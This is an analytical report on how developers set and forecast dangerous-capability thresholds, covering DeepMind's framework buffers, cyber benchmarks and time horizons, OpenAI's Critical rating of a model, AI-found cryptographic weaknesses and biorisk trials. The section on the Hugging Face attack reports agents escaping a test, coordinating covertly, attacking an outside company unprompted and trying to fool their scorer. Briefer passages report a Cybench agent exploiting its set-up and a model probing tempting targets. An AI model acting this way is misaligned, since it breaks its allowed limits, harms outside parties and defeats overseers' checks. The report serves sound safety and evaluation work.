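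Under the 2024 version, Google DeepMind aimed to run a round of tests every time a model's effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Under the first rule, tests would happen about every nine months if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and about every five months if it grew a hundredfold. Tying tests to compute has an advantage over a fixed calendar because testing becomes more frequent when development speeds up.

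In the second version of the framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind renamed the pass mark an "alert threshold" and said that it might test more often or move the threshold if progress became too fast for the buffer. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier case for its safety. Lighter checks on intermediate versions are supposed to catch such gains. An alert no longer depends only on a test score and can also draw on expert judgement.

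The size of the buffer follows from the growth rate. Google's thresholds are not stated in hours, but METR's time horizon makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

alert level = critical level / 2^(months between tests / doubling time)

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 1.8 between tests six months apart, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of 3.2. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical critical level of 40 hours.

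| Months between tests | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Alert level | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 30 hours | 1.8 times | 22 hours |
| 6 | 1.8 times | 22 hours | 3.2 times | 13 hours |
| 12 | 3.3 times | 12 hours | 10 times | 4 hours |

Suppose a developer tests every six months and sets its alert level at 22 hours because it expects a seven-month doubling time, but growth then speeds up to a doubling every 3.6 months. A model that scores just under 22 hours doesn't trigger the alert, but the developer's models reach 40 hours about three months later. The developer doesn't find out until the next test, three months after that. To keep the same alert level, it would have to test about every three months.

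Such a change is plausible. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the length of tasks leading models can complete in its narrow set of cyber tests has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling time has shortened. If a developer bases its buffer on the average growth rate over several years, the buffer will be too small whenever recent growth is faster than that average.

Averages also hide the jumps between models. METR's central estimate rose by a factor of 2.5 from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. If that jump was not measurement error, an alert level at 22 hours would have been too high to give a warning one model ahead of a 40-hour threshold.

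Testing every new model before release, as the current framework requires, makes such a jump less dangerous for the public, because the developer can discover it before outsiders get access. Testing helps less with theft, because a thief could take the weights as soon as training ends, before the evaluators have finished. The 2024 framework recognised this problem and said that Google DeepMind would pause further development, or add other protections such as more precise tests, if a model reached the early-warning threshold before suitable security was ready.

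The buffer must also cover the time needed to prepare safeguards. If a developer tests every six months and needs three more months to strengthen its security, the buffer must cover nine months of growth. Growth over that period is a factor of 2.4 at the slower doubling time and 5.7 at the faster one, so the alert level for a 40-hour threshold drops to 16 or 7 hours, respectively.

### The cost of a large buffer

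A cautious developer could respond by setting the alert level very low. It might allow for six months of growth at the faster rate (a factor of 3.2), for better scaffolds that could double the horizon, and for a measurement that could be half the true value. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 13, which puts the alert level at a little over three hours. If the allowances for scaffolds and measurement error prove unnecessary, the alert will come 13 months before the developer's models reach 40 hours, even at the faster growth rate.

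When such an early alarm goes off, people have to investigate it and may delay a product. A three-hour task is also a poor imitation of a 40-hour one, so the lower the alert level, the more its meaning depends on assuming that whatever helps models with short tasks will also help them with long ones. Frequent testing is a better way to gain safety than a huge buffer, if the developer can manage it.

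Google's framework allows for false alarms. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is still far from that level and the risk remains acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible if the original threshold was a bad guess, but Google makes that judgement itself, and it has the most reason to decide the guess was bad when a launch is near. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found the new version better than its predecessors but still dependent on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

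Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on a site that tracks AI companies' documents. This is how the system is meant to work, with the alert coming before a model reaches the critical level. To judge whether the gap between the two levels was large enough, one would also need to know how long later models took to reach the critical level and whether the safeguards were ready by then.

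### How weak tests delay detection

The buffer calculation assumes that a test reliably detects an ability once a model has it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) analyses what happens when tests can miss abilities. It places all dangerous abilities on one scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples, and estimates how dangerous a model is by the highest level that any test detects. It assumes that tests never report an ability the model lacks, so the estimate is always a lower bound.

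The quality of testing at each level of the scale is a detection rate. Once a model has advanced to the top of the scale, the chance that no test has revealed that it crossed the threshold is:

P(missed) = exp(−(sum of detection rate × width over the range above the threshold))

For example, the threshold might be 5. Tests have a rate of 0.5 between 5 and 6, but only 0.1 from 6 to 10, because the evaluators have built few tests at those levels. The sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, so the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−0.9), or 41%. If the rate between 5 and 6 were 2, the sum would be 2.4 and the chance would fall to 9%.

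Bova and colleagues compared a strong and a weak set of tests under different kinds of coverage. The two sets' detection rates differ by a factor of four. The delays in the table are averages over only the cases in which the tests detect the crossing. One step is the time models take to advance by one unit of danger.

| Coverage of the scale | Strong tests: chance of missing | Strong tests: delay | Weak tests: chance of missing | Weak tests: delay |
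|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even coverage, threshold at 5 | almost 0 | 0.5 steps | just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Few tests above 6, threshold at 5 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps | 40% | 1.3 steps |
| Few tests above 6, threshold set above 6 | over 80% | about 1 step | over 80% | about 1 step |

If a step takes six months and coverage is even, strong tests detect the crossing about three months late and weak tests about nine months late. The last row is more worrying, because even strong tests miss the crossing more than four times out of five when the threshold lies beyond the range they cover well. The delay of one step in that row looks tolerable only because it excludes undetected crossings.

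The numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured detection rates for real tests in these units. But the pattern fits a problem developers do have. Easy tests are quick to write and models soon pass them all, while tests of the most severe abilities take much longer to build. A suite can therefore look thorough but have very few tests near the threshold.

Bova and colleagues recommend balancing tests near the current frontier with tests of more severe abilities. When they moved the good tests to the range above 6 and left the threshold at 5, the expected delay grew by about one step. Evaluators also had a much worse idea of the level of danger as models became more dangerous, and so had less time to prepare.

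The interval between tests also delays detection. If evaluators run perfect tests every six months, and a model is equally likely to cross the threshold at any time, they detect the crossing three months late on average. If each round instead has an independent 50% chance of detecting the ability, they need one extra round on average, and the average delay rises to nine months. Testing every three months would halve that to four and a half months.

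That calculation probably makes frequent testing look better than it is, since successive rounds are rarely independent. Repeating a test with the same poor scaffold will tend to give the same wrong answer. In Bova and colleagues' model, repeating an unchanged test adds no information, and developers learn more only from new tests or from harder ones that an improved AI model can now pass. Under that assumption, a developer with a fixed budget might do better to run fewer rounds and spend the savings on elicitation and new tasks.

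The model leaves out false alarms, which affect how people react to real ones. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to good testing, in which staff dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then focus on justifying that decision, especially when a deadline is tight. A test can therefore detect a dangerous ability promptly without anyone acting on the result.

### The European Union's request for dates

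In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said it intended to forecast when its models would reach critical levels. Developers have since come under some pressure in Europe to make such forecasts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, but as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, it is designed to help companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

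Companies that sign the chapter define risk tiers for their models, largely in terms of capabilities. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must give their reasons, including their assumptions and uncertainties.

The details are still under discussion. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the third meeting of the signatories' taskforce considered a proposal for companies to make these estimates using structured forecasting methods. The Commission is also considering aggregate forecasts for the whole industry.

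Combining companies' forecasts could help estimate when the first developer will cross a threshold, which no single company's forecast does. If five companies each see a 20% chance of passing the next tier within a year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one will pass it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If all five depend on the same technical advance and would succeed or fail together, the probability is still 20%. Averaging the forecasts gives 20% in both cases, so a regulator would also have to ask what the forecasts have in common.

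Comparing the forecasts may be harder than combining them. Each company defines its own tiers, and one company's next tier may be another's current one. A company knows its release plans and unpublished results, which should make its estimate better than an outsider's. But it has a reason to prefer a late date, because people may respond to an early one by asking whether its safeguards will be ready. Regulators could check for such a bias by comparing old estimates with what happened, as long as companies keep their tiers and tests the same for long enough.

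## Cyber attack tasks and the capabilities that appeared in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI declared that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber security, the highest in the company's safety framework. Two months earlier, other OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and a model from Anthropic had found a serious weakness in a proposed standard for digital signatures. Researchers had been scoring models on hacking tasks since 2024, so the trends in those scores can be checked against these dates.

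### Hacking tasks ordered by the fastest team

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams look for security flaws that the organisers have planted, and use them to retrieve a secret string called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four competitions aimed at professionals. Sixteen tasks are about cryptography and eight are about websites. The benchmark orders the tasks by first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to submit the flag. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

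The teams had good reason to hurry, because being first earns extra points or prizes. Their times predicted fairly well which tasks models could solve. When Zhang and colleagues published the benchmark in August 2024, no model working without hints could solve a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. Of the tasks at or below 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks, or eight with a better scaffold and three attempts. First solve time was a less reliable guide to difficulty among the easy tasks. All eight models failed one 4-minute task, while four of them solved an 11-minute one.

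First solve time differs from an ordinary human baseline in several ways, and the errors don't all point in the same direction.

The fastest team can be much faster than a typical team. The smallest of the four competitions had around 500 teams and the largest nearly 4,500. If a team one standard deviation better than the middle team needed half the time on a given task, the fastest of 500 teams would be about 8 times as fast as the middle one, and the fastest of 4,500 about 12 times. The same task could therefore get a shorter time just because more teams entered. Teams also split up the work, so if three members spend an hour on a task together, the recorded time is one hour, not three.

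Late starts, by contrast, inflate the recorded times. In two of the competitions, the clock starts when the event opens, not when a team opens the task. A team that spends five hours on other problems and then solves a task in one hour gets a time of six hours. The largest competition published no first solve times, so Zhang and colleagues used the fastest of the eight teams that had solved every task, though another team may have been quicker on any single task.

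One recorded solve time is close to a guess. The organisers of a Hong Kong competition announced the first solves of a task 4 hours 52 minutes after the start. They had released a second batch of tasks at the four-hour mark without listing its contents. Because the organisers had labelled the task easy, Zhang and colleagues assumed that it came from the second batch and recorded 52 minutes. If the task was available from the start, the true time is 5.6 times as long.

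Models soon solved tasks with first solve times above 11 minutes. In a joint test by the US and UK governments, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given more steps and a different scaffold, solved 26.5% of Cybench, including a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes. By the end of 2025, sixteen months after Cybench was published, the best score was 82%, well above the forecasts made early that year. This left about seven unsolved tasks to separate the best models.

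The original results contained a hint of this. Zhang and colleagues also split each task into smaller questions, each with its own answer. OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 10% of the whole tasks but answered 47% of the smaller questions, more than any other model in the single-attempt runs. A forecaster who looked only at completed tasks would have ranked it below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Another weakness of old competition tasks is that their solutions are on the internet. Sean Peters, a software engineer who ran several of these benchmarks in 2025, found that models searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their access. Memorized solutions and web searches probably don't account for most of the rise, though. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the security company Irregular, describes similar gains on the company's private challenges, some of which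 no model could previously solve.

### Time horizons for cyber tasks

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) was an early use of METR's method on hacking tasks. It used five benchmarks, including Cybench, with tasks that take people from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling every five months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of cyber tasks and has timed experts on more than a third of them. It reports the horizon at 80% reliability, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a third study, by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts.

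| | Peters, July 2025 | AISI, February 2026 | Lyptus Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | five benchmarks, up to 25 hours | own suite, up to 12 hours | 291 tasks |
| Human times | mostly estimates made with AI help | over a third timed, the rest expert estimates | ten experts took part |
| Budget per task | one attempt, at most 25 tool calls | 2.5 million tokens | 2 million tokens |
| Horizon | 6 minutes at 50% | 16 minutes at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 3.1 hours at 50% |
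| Doubling time | 5 months | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |

Models read and write in fragments of words called tokens, so a token limit caps how long a model can work on a task.

The recent doubling times agree well, but the horizons do not. Lyptus Research's 3.1-hour horizon is for models from February 2026. Projecting it back to April 2025 at its own doubling time gives a little under an hour, more than nine times what Peters found for a model released that month. AISI's figure is much closer to Lyptus Research's. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, AISI's 16 minutes at 80% success is equivalent to about an hour and a half at 50%. Lyptus Research's trend gives just under two hours for the same date.

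First solve times may explain much of the discrepancy. Peters used them directly for Cybench and as reference points for estimating how long other competition tasks take. A reader objected that they record the fastest group rather than a typical expert, and Peters agreed this could be a significant reason his horizons were so low. His models also had few steps to work with. In the follow-up *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) adds that all of his longer tasks came from competitions, which represent a small part of real offensive work.

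In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Leaving out any single model kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the acceleration did not depend on one unusual result. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which arrived in April 2026, far exceeded both trends.

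It is hard to say how far they exceeded them, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human baselines for those six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted the token limit. A perfect record on six tasks is compatible with a true success rate of only 61% on tasks of that kind, because a model with that rate would solve all six about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05).

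### What a larger budget adds

The token limit keeps AISI's results comparable over time, but it also makes models look weaker than they are. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Lyptus Research found that raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress in models.

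An attacker can spend more tokens without any special skill, so a threshold defined by what a model can do "with the right tools and access" has no single position on a chart of results at 2 million tokens. A forecaster would have to specify the token budget as well as the horizon, and be ready to revise the predicted date if running models gets cheaper.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Break-ins at real organisations usually involve many steps, and the result of each step determines what to do next. AISI therefore built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, while the other imitates an industrial control system and takes seven.

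AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in the corporate network scenario, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the token limit to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimates that those steps would take an expert only 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). The remaining ten steps take longer on average, so the step count overstates how close the model came to finishing. On the industrial network, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps and never got past the third.

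A few months later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had never completed the industrial attack. Developers who test a model once and then keep training it could miss a change of this size.

The ranges are easier than real targets because the attacker starts with access to the network and nobody defends it. AISI is adding active defences to its future tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives a more general reason to expect benchmarks to be easier than real work. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, so developers can readily train models on similar ones. This applies strongly to hacking, because a program can often check whether an attack worked.

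### How OpenAI decided that a model was Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can attack many well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The level below is High, which OpenAI first applied to a model's cyber abilities in February 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations that were only a few days old. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's activity as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two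 days later, with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

Benchmarks contributed to the decision but could not have been enough on their own. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from publicly known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it made another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the threshold concerns unknown flaws, and a perfect score on known flaws does not show what a model can do with unknown ones.

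More direct evidence came from Astra's discovery of new flaws. It found and used two during the second test without being asked to look for new ones. Security experts then directed it at a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it turned previously unknown flaws in both into working attacks. An OpenAI vice-president told reporters that Astra could do this "across many well-protected systems", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

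That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the examples OpenAI described, which cover a browser and an operating system. The generalisation is plausible, because both are among the hardest targets in ordinary use and the company may have tested more. The conclusion still rested on expert judgement rather than a threshold score, which is probably the right way to make such a decision but makes it difficult to forecast. Someone in 2025 trying to forecast the announcement date would have had to predict when OpenAI would run such an exercise and how many systems it would count as "many".

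Anthropic, by contrast, set no formal threshold for cyber attacks in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed them as an ability to keep investigating. Its precautions have not depended on declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) described tighter security around its most capable models and new safeguards against developing attacks on widely used cryptography, without tying either to a capability level. This approach lets a company act sooner, because it doesn't have to prove that a model has reached a threshold. But it also leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to, and forecasters with no threshold crossing to predict.

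### Cryptography in July and December

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 100 bits would make an attack 2^50 times easier. The HAWK work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes both the HAWK attack and a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affects systems in use.

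Such results are easier to trust than many claims about AI. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the keys. Theoretical speed-ups such as the AES result need more care because, even when a computer can check the proof, an expert still has to check that the theorem is the right one.

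Anthropic and OpenAI announced more serious findings on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't share the flaws. Both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to those standards but will now do so by mid-2027.

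No time horizon covers this kind of work, because METR's method requires human completion times and nobody had finished this task. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack, which gives only a lower limit on how long they would have needed. Cybench's 16 cryptography tasks are a poor substitute, because each contains a deliberately planted flaw and is known to have a solution, whereas a researcher studying a new scheme doesn't know whether it has a flaw.

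### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether models can build attacks on flaws they are given. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, including Ajeya Cotra, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

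A much smaller version of the problem had appeared in Cybench two years earlier. In early runs, an agent used a gap in the test's set-up to get into the computer that held the flag, without solving the task. Zhang and colleagues closed the gap and inspected every run by hand.

Astra, the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were therefore below the level at which the framework requires its strongest safeguards. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but the agents were running in an internal test without them.

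Benchmark trends could not have predicted when this event would happen. Cyber benchmarks usually give one agent a task and record whether it succeeds. They don't measure what hundreds of agents can do together, or whether an agent will attack something outside the task. OpenAI has since built a test for such attacks, which places tempting targets around very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra tried in none. Astra is the more capable model, so a trend in capability would have wrongly predicted more attempts from it.

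### Whether any trend had dated these abilities

Some forecasters tried to connect hacking scores to real attacks. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, converted projected Cybench scores into a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which an AI has a 50% success rate, measured by how long a top five-person team would take. Fixing the team size addresses some problems with first solve times. Dean also allowed for competition tasks being much easier than most real hacking, but had to use judgement to set the size of that allowance because there was no data on how models performed against real targets.

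The table shows when the published trends would have predicted several things that models did in 2026. It extends each trend from its last observation at a constant doubling time. The date for HAWK assumes that the attack would have taken one expert two years, or 4,000 hours.

| Trend | Starting point | Level | Date on the trend | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 50% horizon | 6 minutes, April 2025 | 8 hours | December 2027 | Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks by May 2026 |
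| AISI, 80% horizon | 16 minutes, September 2025 | 8 hours | August 2027 | the same |
| AISI, steps on the corporate network | 9.8 steps, February 2026 | all 32 steps | February 2027 | Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts by May 2026 |
| Lyptus Research, 50% horizon | 3.1 hours, February 2026 | 4,000 hours | January 2031 | Mythos Preview found the HAWK attack by July 2026 |

Every date is too late, by between nine months and four and a half years. Peters wrote that a horizon of a week was a little over five years away, which is longer than his numbers imply. If the horizon doubles every five months, it grows from 6 minutes to a 40-hour week in 43 months.

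In some respects, the comparison makes the trends look worse than they should. The levels were chosen in hindsight, and nobody had named them as thresholds beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been below AISI's fitted line, which would make the August 2027 date too late. The token budget also makes a large difference on the networks. If a model with 100 million tokens completes 59% more steps than the 9.8 in the table, the date moves from February 2027 to September 2026, which is still several months after the event.

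AISI had not offered its trend as a forecast. It states that the evidence does not show when AI will reach a particular threshold, or how well these abilities would work against defended systems. But by late 2025 the trends showed that the length of tasks models could complete was growing from minutes to hours within a year or two, which was enough to justify preparing. OpenAI's capability levels gave a similar warning, with seven months between its first High model and its first Critical one. That left some time to build safeguards, but not much.

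### One success or half of all attempts

The last row of the table compares Lyptus Research's trend, which concerns tasks that a model completes half the time, with the HAWK attack, which was a single success. If the success curve for cyber tasks is as steep as GPT-5's for software tasks, a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours has a 0.3% chance of completing a 4,000-hour task, or about one success in 340 such tasks. A curve fitted to tasks of minutes and hours is unreliable that far out, but it shows that a model with a modest horizon can occasionally complete a much longer task. Estimating a success rate from the HAWK attack would require knowing how many other schemes the model had tried and failed to break.

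The failures may hardly matter to an attacker. If a model has a 1% chance of breaking into any one of 300 unrelated organisations, the chance of at least one success is 95%. A flaw in software that millions of people use only has to be found once. These are good reasons not to set a cyber threshold at a 50% success rate. They apply less to an attacker who wants one particular target, because a model that fails on a task usually fails again. Failed attempts against a defended network can also alert the defenders, which doesn't happen on AISI's ranges.

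The same reasoning applies to safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests designed to bypass its training. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. OpenAI therefore has other systems that watch for misuse across conversations.

More people can now make such attempts. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a study RAND did for AISI of how much AI helps people below expert level. Participants had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, and both novices and technical users found the harder competition tasks very difficult. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that by June 2026, people without cyber expertise could solve all of those tasks by using agents. These results are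 better evidence of uplift than a model's score, though the tasks are still competition puzzles.

RAND also points out that tests of attacking ability don't measure what defenders gain from the same models. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. The outcome might depend on how many flaws defenders fix first and whether users install the fixes. Suppose a program has ten flaws and an attacker's model has a 10% chance of finding each, which gives the attacker a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the defender first finds and fixes each flaw with 90% probability, independently of the attacker, the attacker's chance falls to 10%. It falls further if both sides use similar models, which tend to find the same flaws. The attacker's chance remains 65% against anyone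 who has not installed the fixes.

Finding flaws is therefore only part of the defender's work, and AI may speed up the rest much less. Hospitals and water companies run old systems that they can't easily update. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported.

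Cryptography has an unusual advantage here because the world was already replacing its old algorithms. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptographic algorithms, since weak candidates for replacement can fail before anyone depends on them. HAWK is one such candidate. The December findings are more worrying because they concern algorithms already in use.

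Defenders also benefit from getting the strongest models first. The UK AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap was previously 6 to 10 months. If open-weight models are as close behind in cryptography, others could find the December weaknesses in about the time that Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed for moving their own systems. Most organisations will probably need longer to move theirs.

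## Biological weapons thresholds: question sets, forecasts and laboratory trials

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Developers rely instead on indirect evidence: written questions about laboratory work, expert forecasts, trials with harmless materials, and the judgement of specialists who have worked with a model. In 2025, models outscored most virologists on the written questions. In a laboratory trial that summer, access to models of the same generation made no significant difference to how many beginners finished the work.

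### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover troubleshooting laboratory procedures and exclude explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes one model's results on the test and describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. In the version used there, 172 of the 279 questions need an image. A text-only model can attempt only the other 107, so its score isn't comparable with a score on the whole test.

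Unlike Humanity's Last Exam, the VCT has a human baseline. Virologists answered only questions in their own specialties and scored 22.1% on average. This looks low partly because a test-taker has to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Someone with an independent 75% chance of judging each of five statements correctly would get the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75^5).

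The experts answered different questions, so a fair comparison uses the model's score on each expert's own set. By that measure, OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8% overall, beat 94% of the virologists. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist. OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

Anthropic treats any score on the test at or above the expert average as notable, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026. Differences of a few points between models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

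### A date for the score and a probability for the harm

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then estimated the risk again, assuming either that governments and companies had adopted particular safeguards or that AI had particular abilities, such as matching the best virologists on this kind of test.

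*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert's baseline forecast as 0.3% a year. That median rose to 1.5% under several hypothetical AI capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The generalists' median rose less if AI matched the team on the test, from 0.38% to 0.7%.

The experts did not expect AI to match a group of top-performing virologists until after 2030. But the institute found that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, already did, so the forecast was wrong by more than five years.

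That error was about a benchmark score. The forecast of harm is still unresolved, and the outcome in 2028 will provide little evidence about its accuracy. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the true annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if the risk is 1.5%. Rejecting the higher figure at the usual 5% level would take about 200 consecutive years without such an epidemic.

The early match doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is now 1.5%. Experts who thought the match was more than five years away may have pictured a model with many other abilities that o3 lacked. If so, the test was easier than they thought, and passing it is weaker evidence of danger. Or they may have underestimated AI progress in general, in which case the risk could be as high as they said or higher. To find out which, someone would have to ask them again now that they know the result.

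### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of the link between benchmark scores and practical help. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience.

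1. Training. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the groups were drawn.

2. Random assignment. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with language models blocked, including AI summaries in search results.

3. Work. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. They worked alone and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

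4. Scoring. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group they came from.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
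| Growing cells, people with high attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The 95% interval for the main ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With a 6.6% success rate in the internet group, the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out a large benefit from AI. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' success counts equal.

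The interval is wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of beginners' odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

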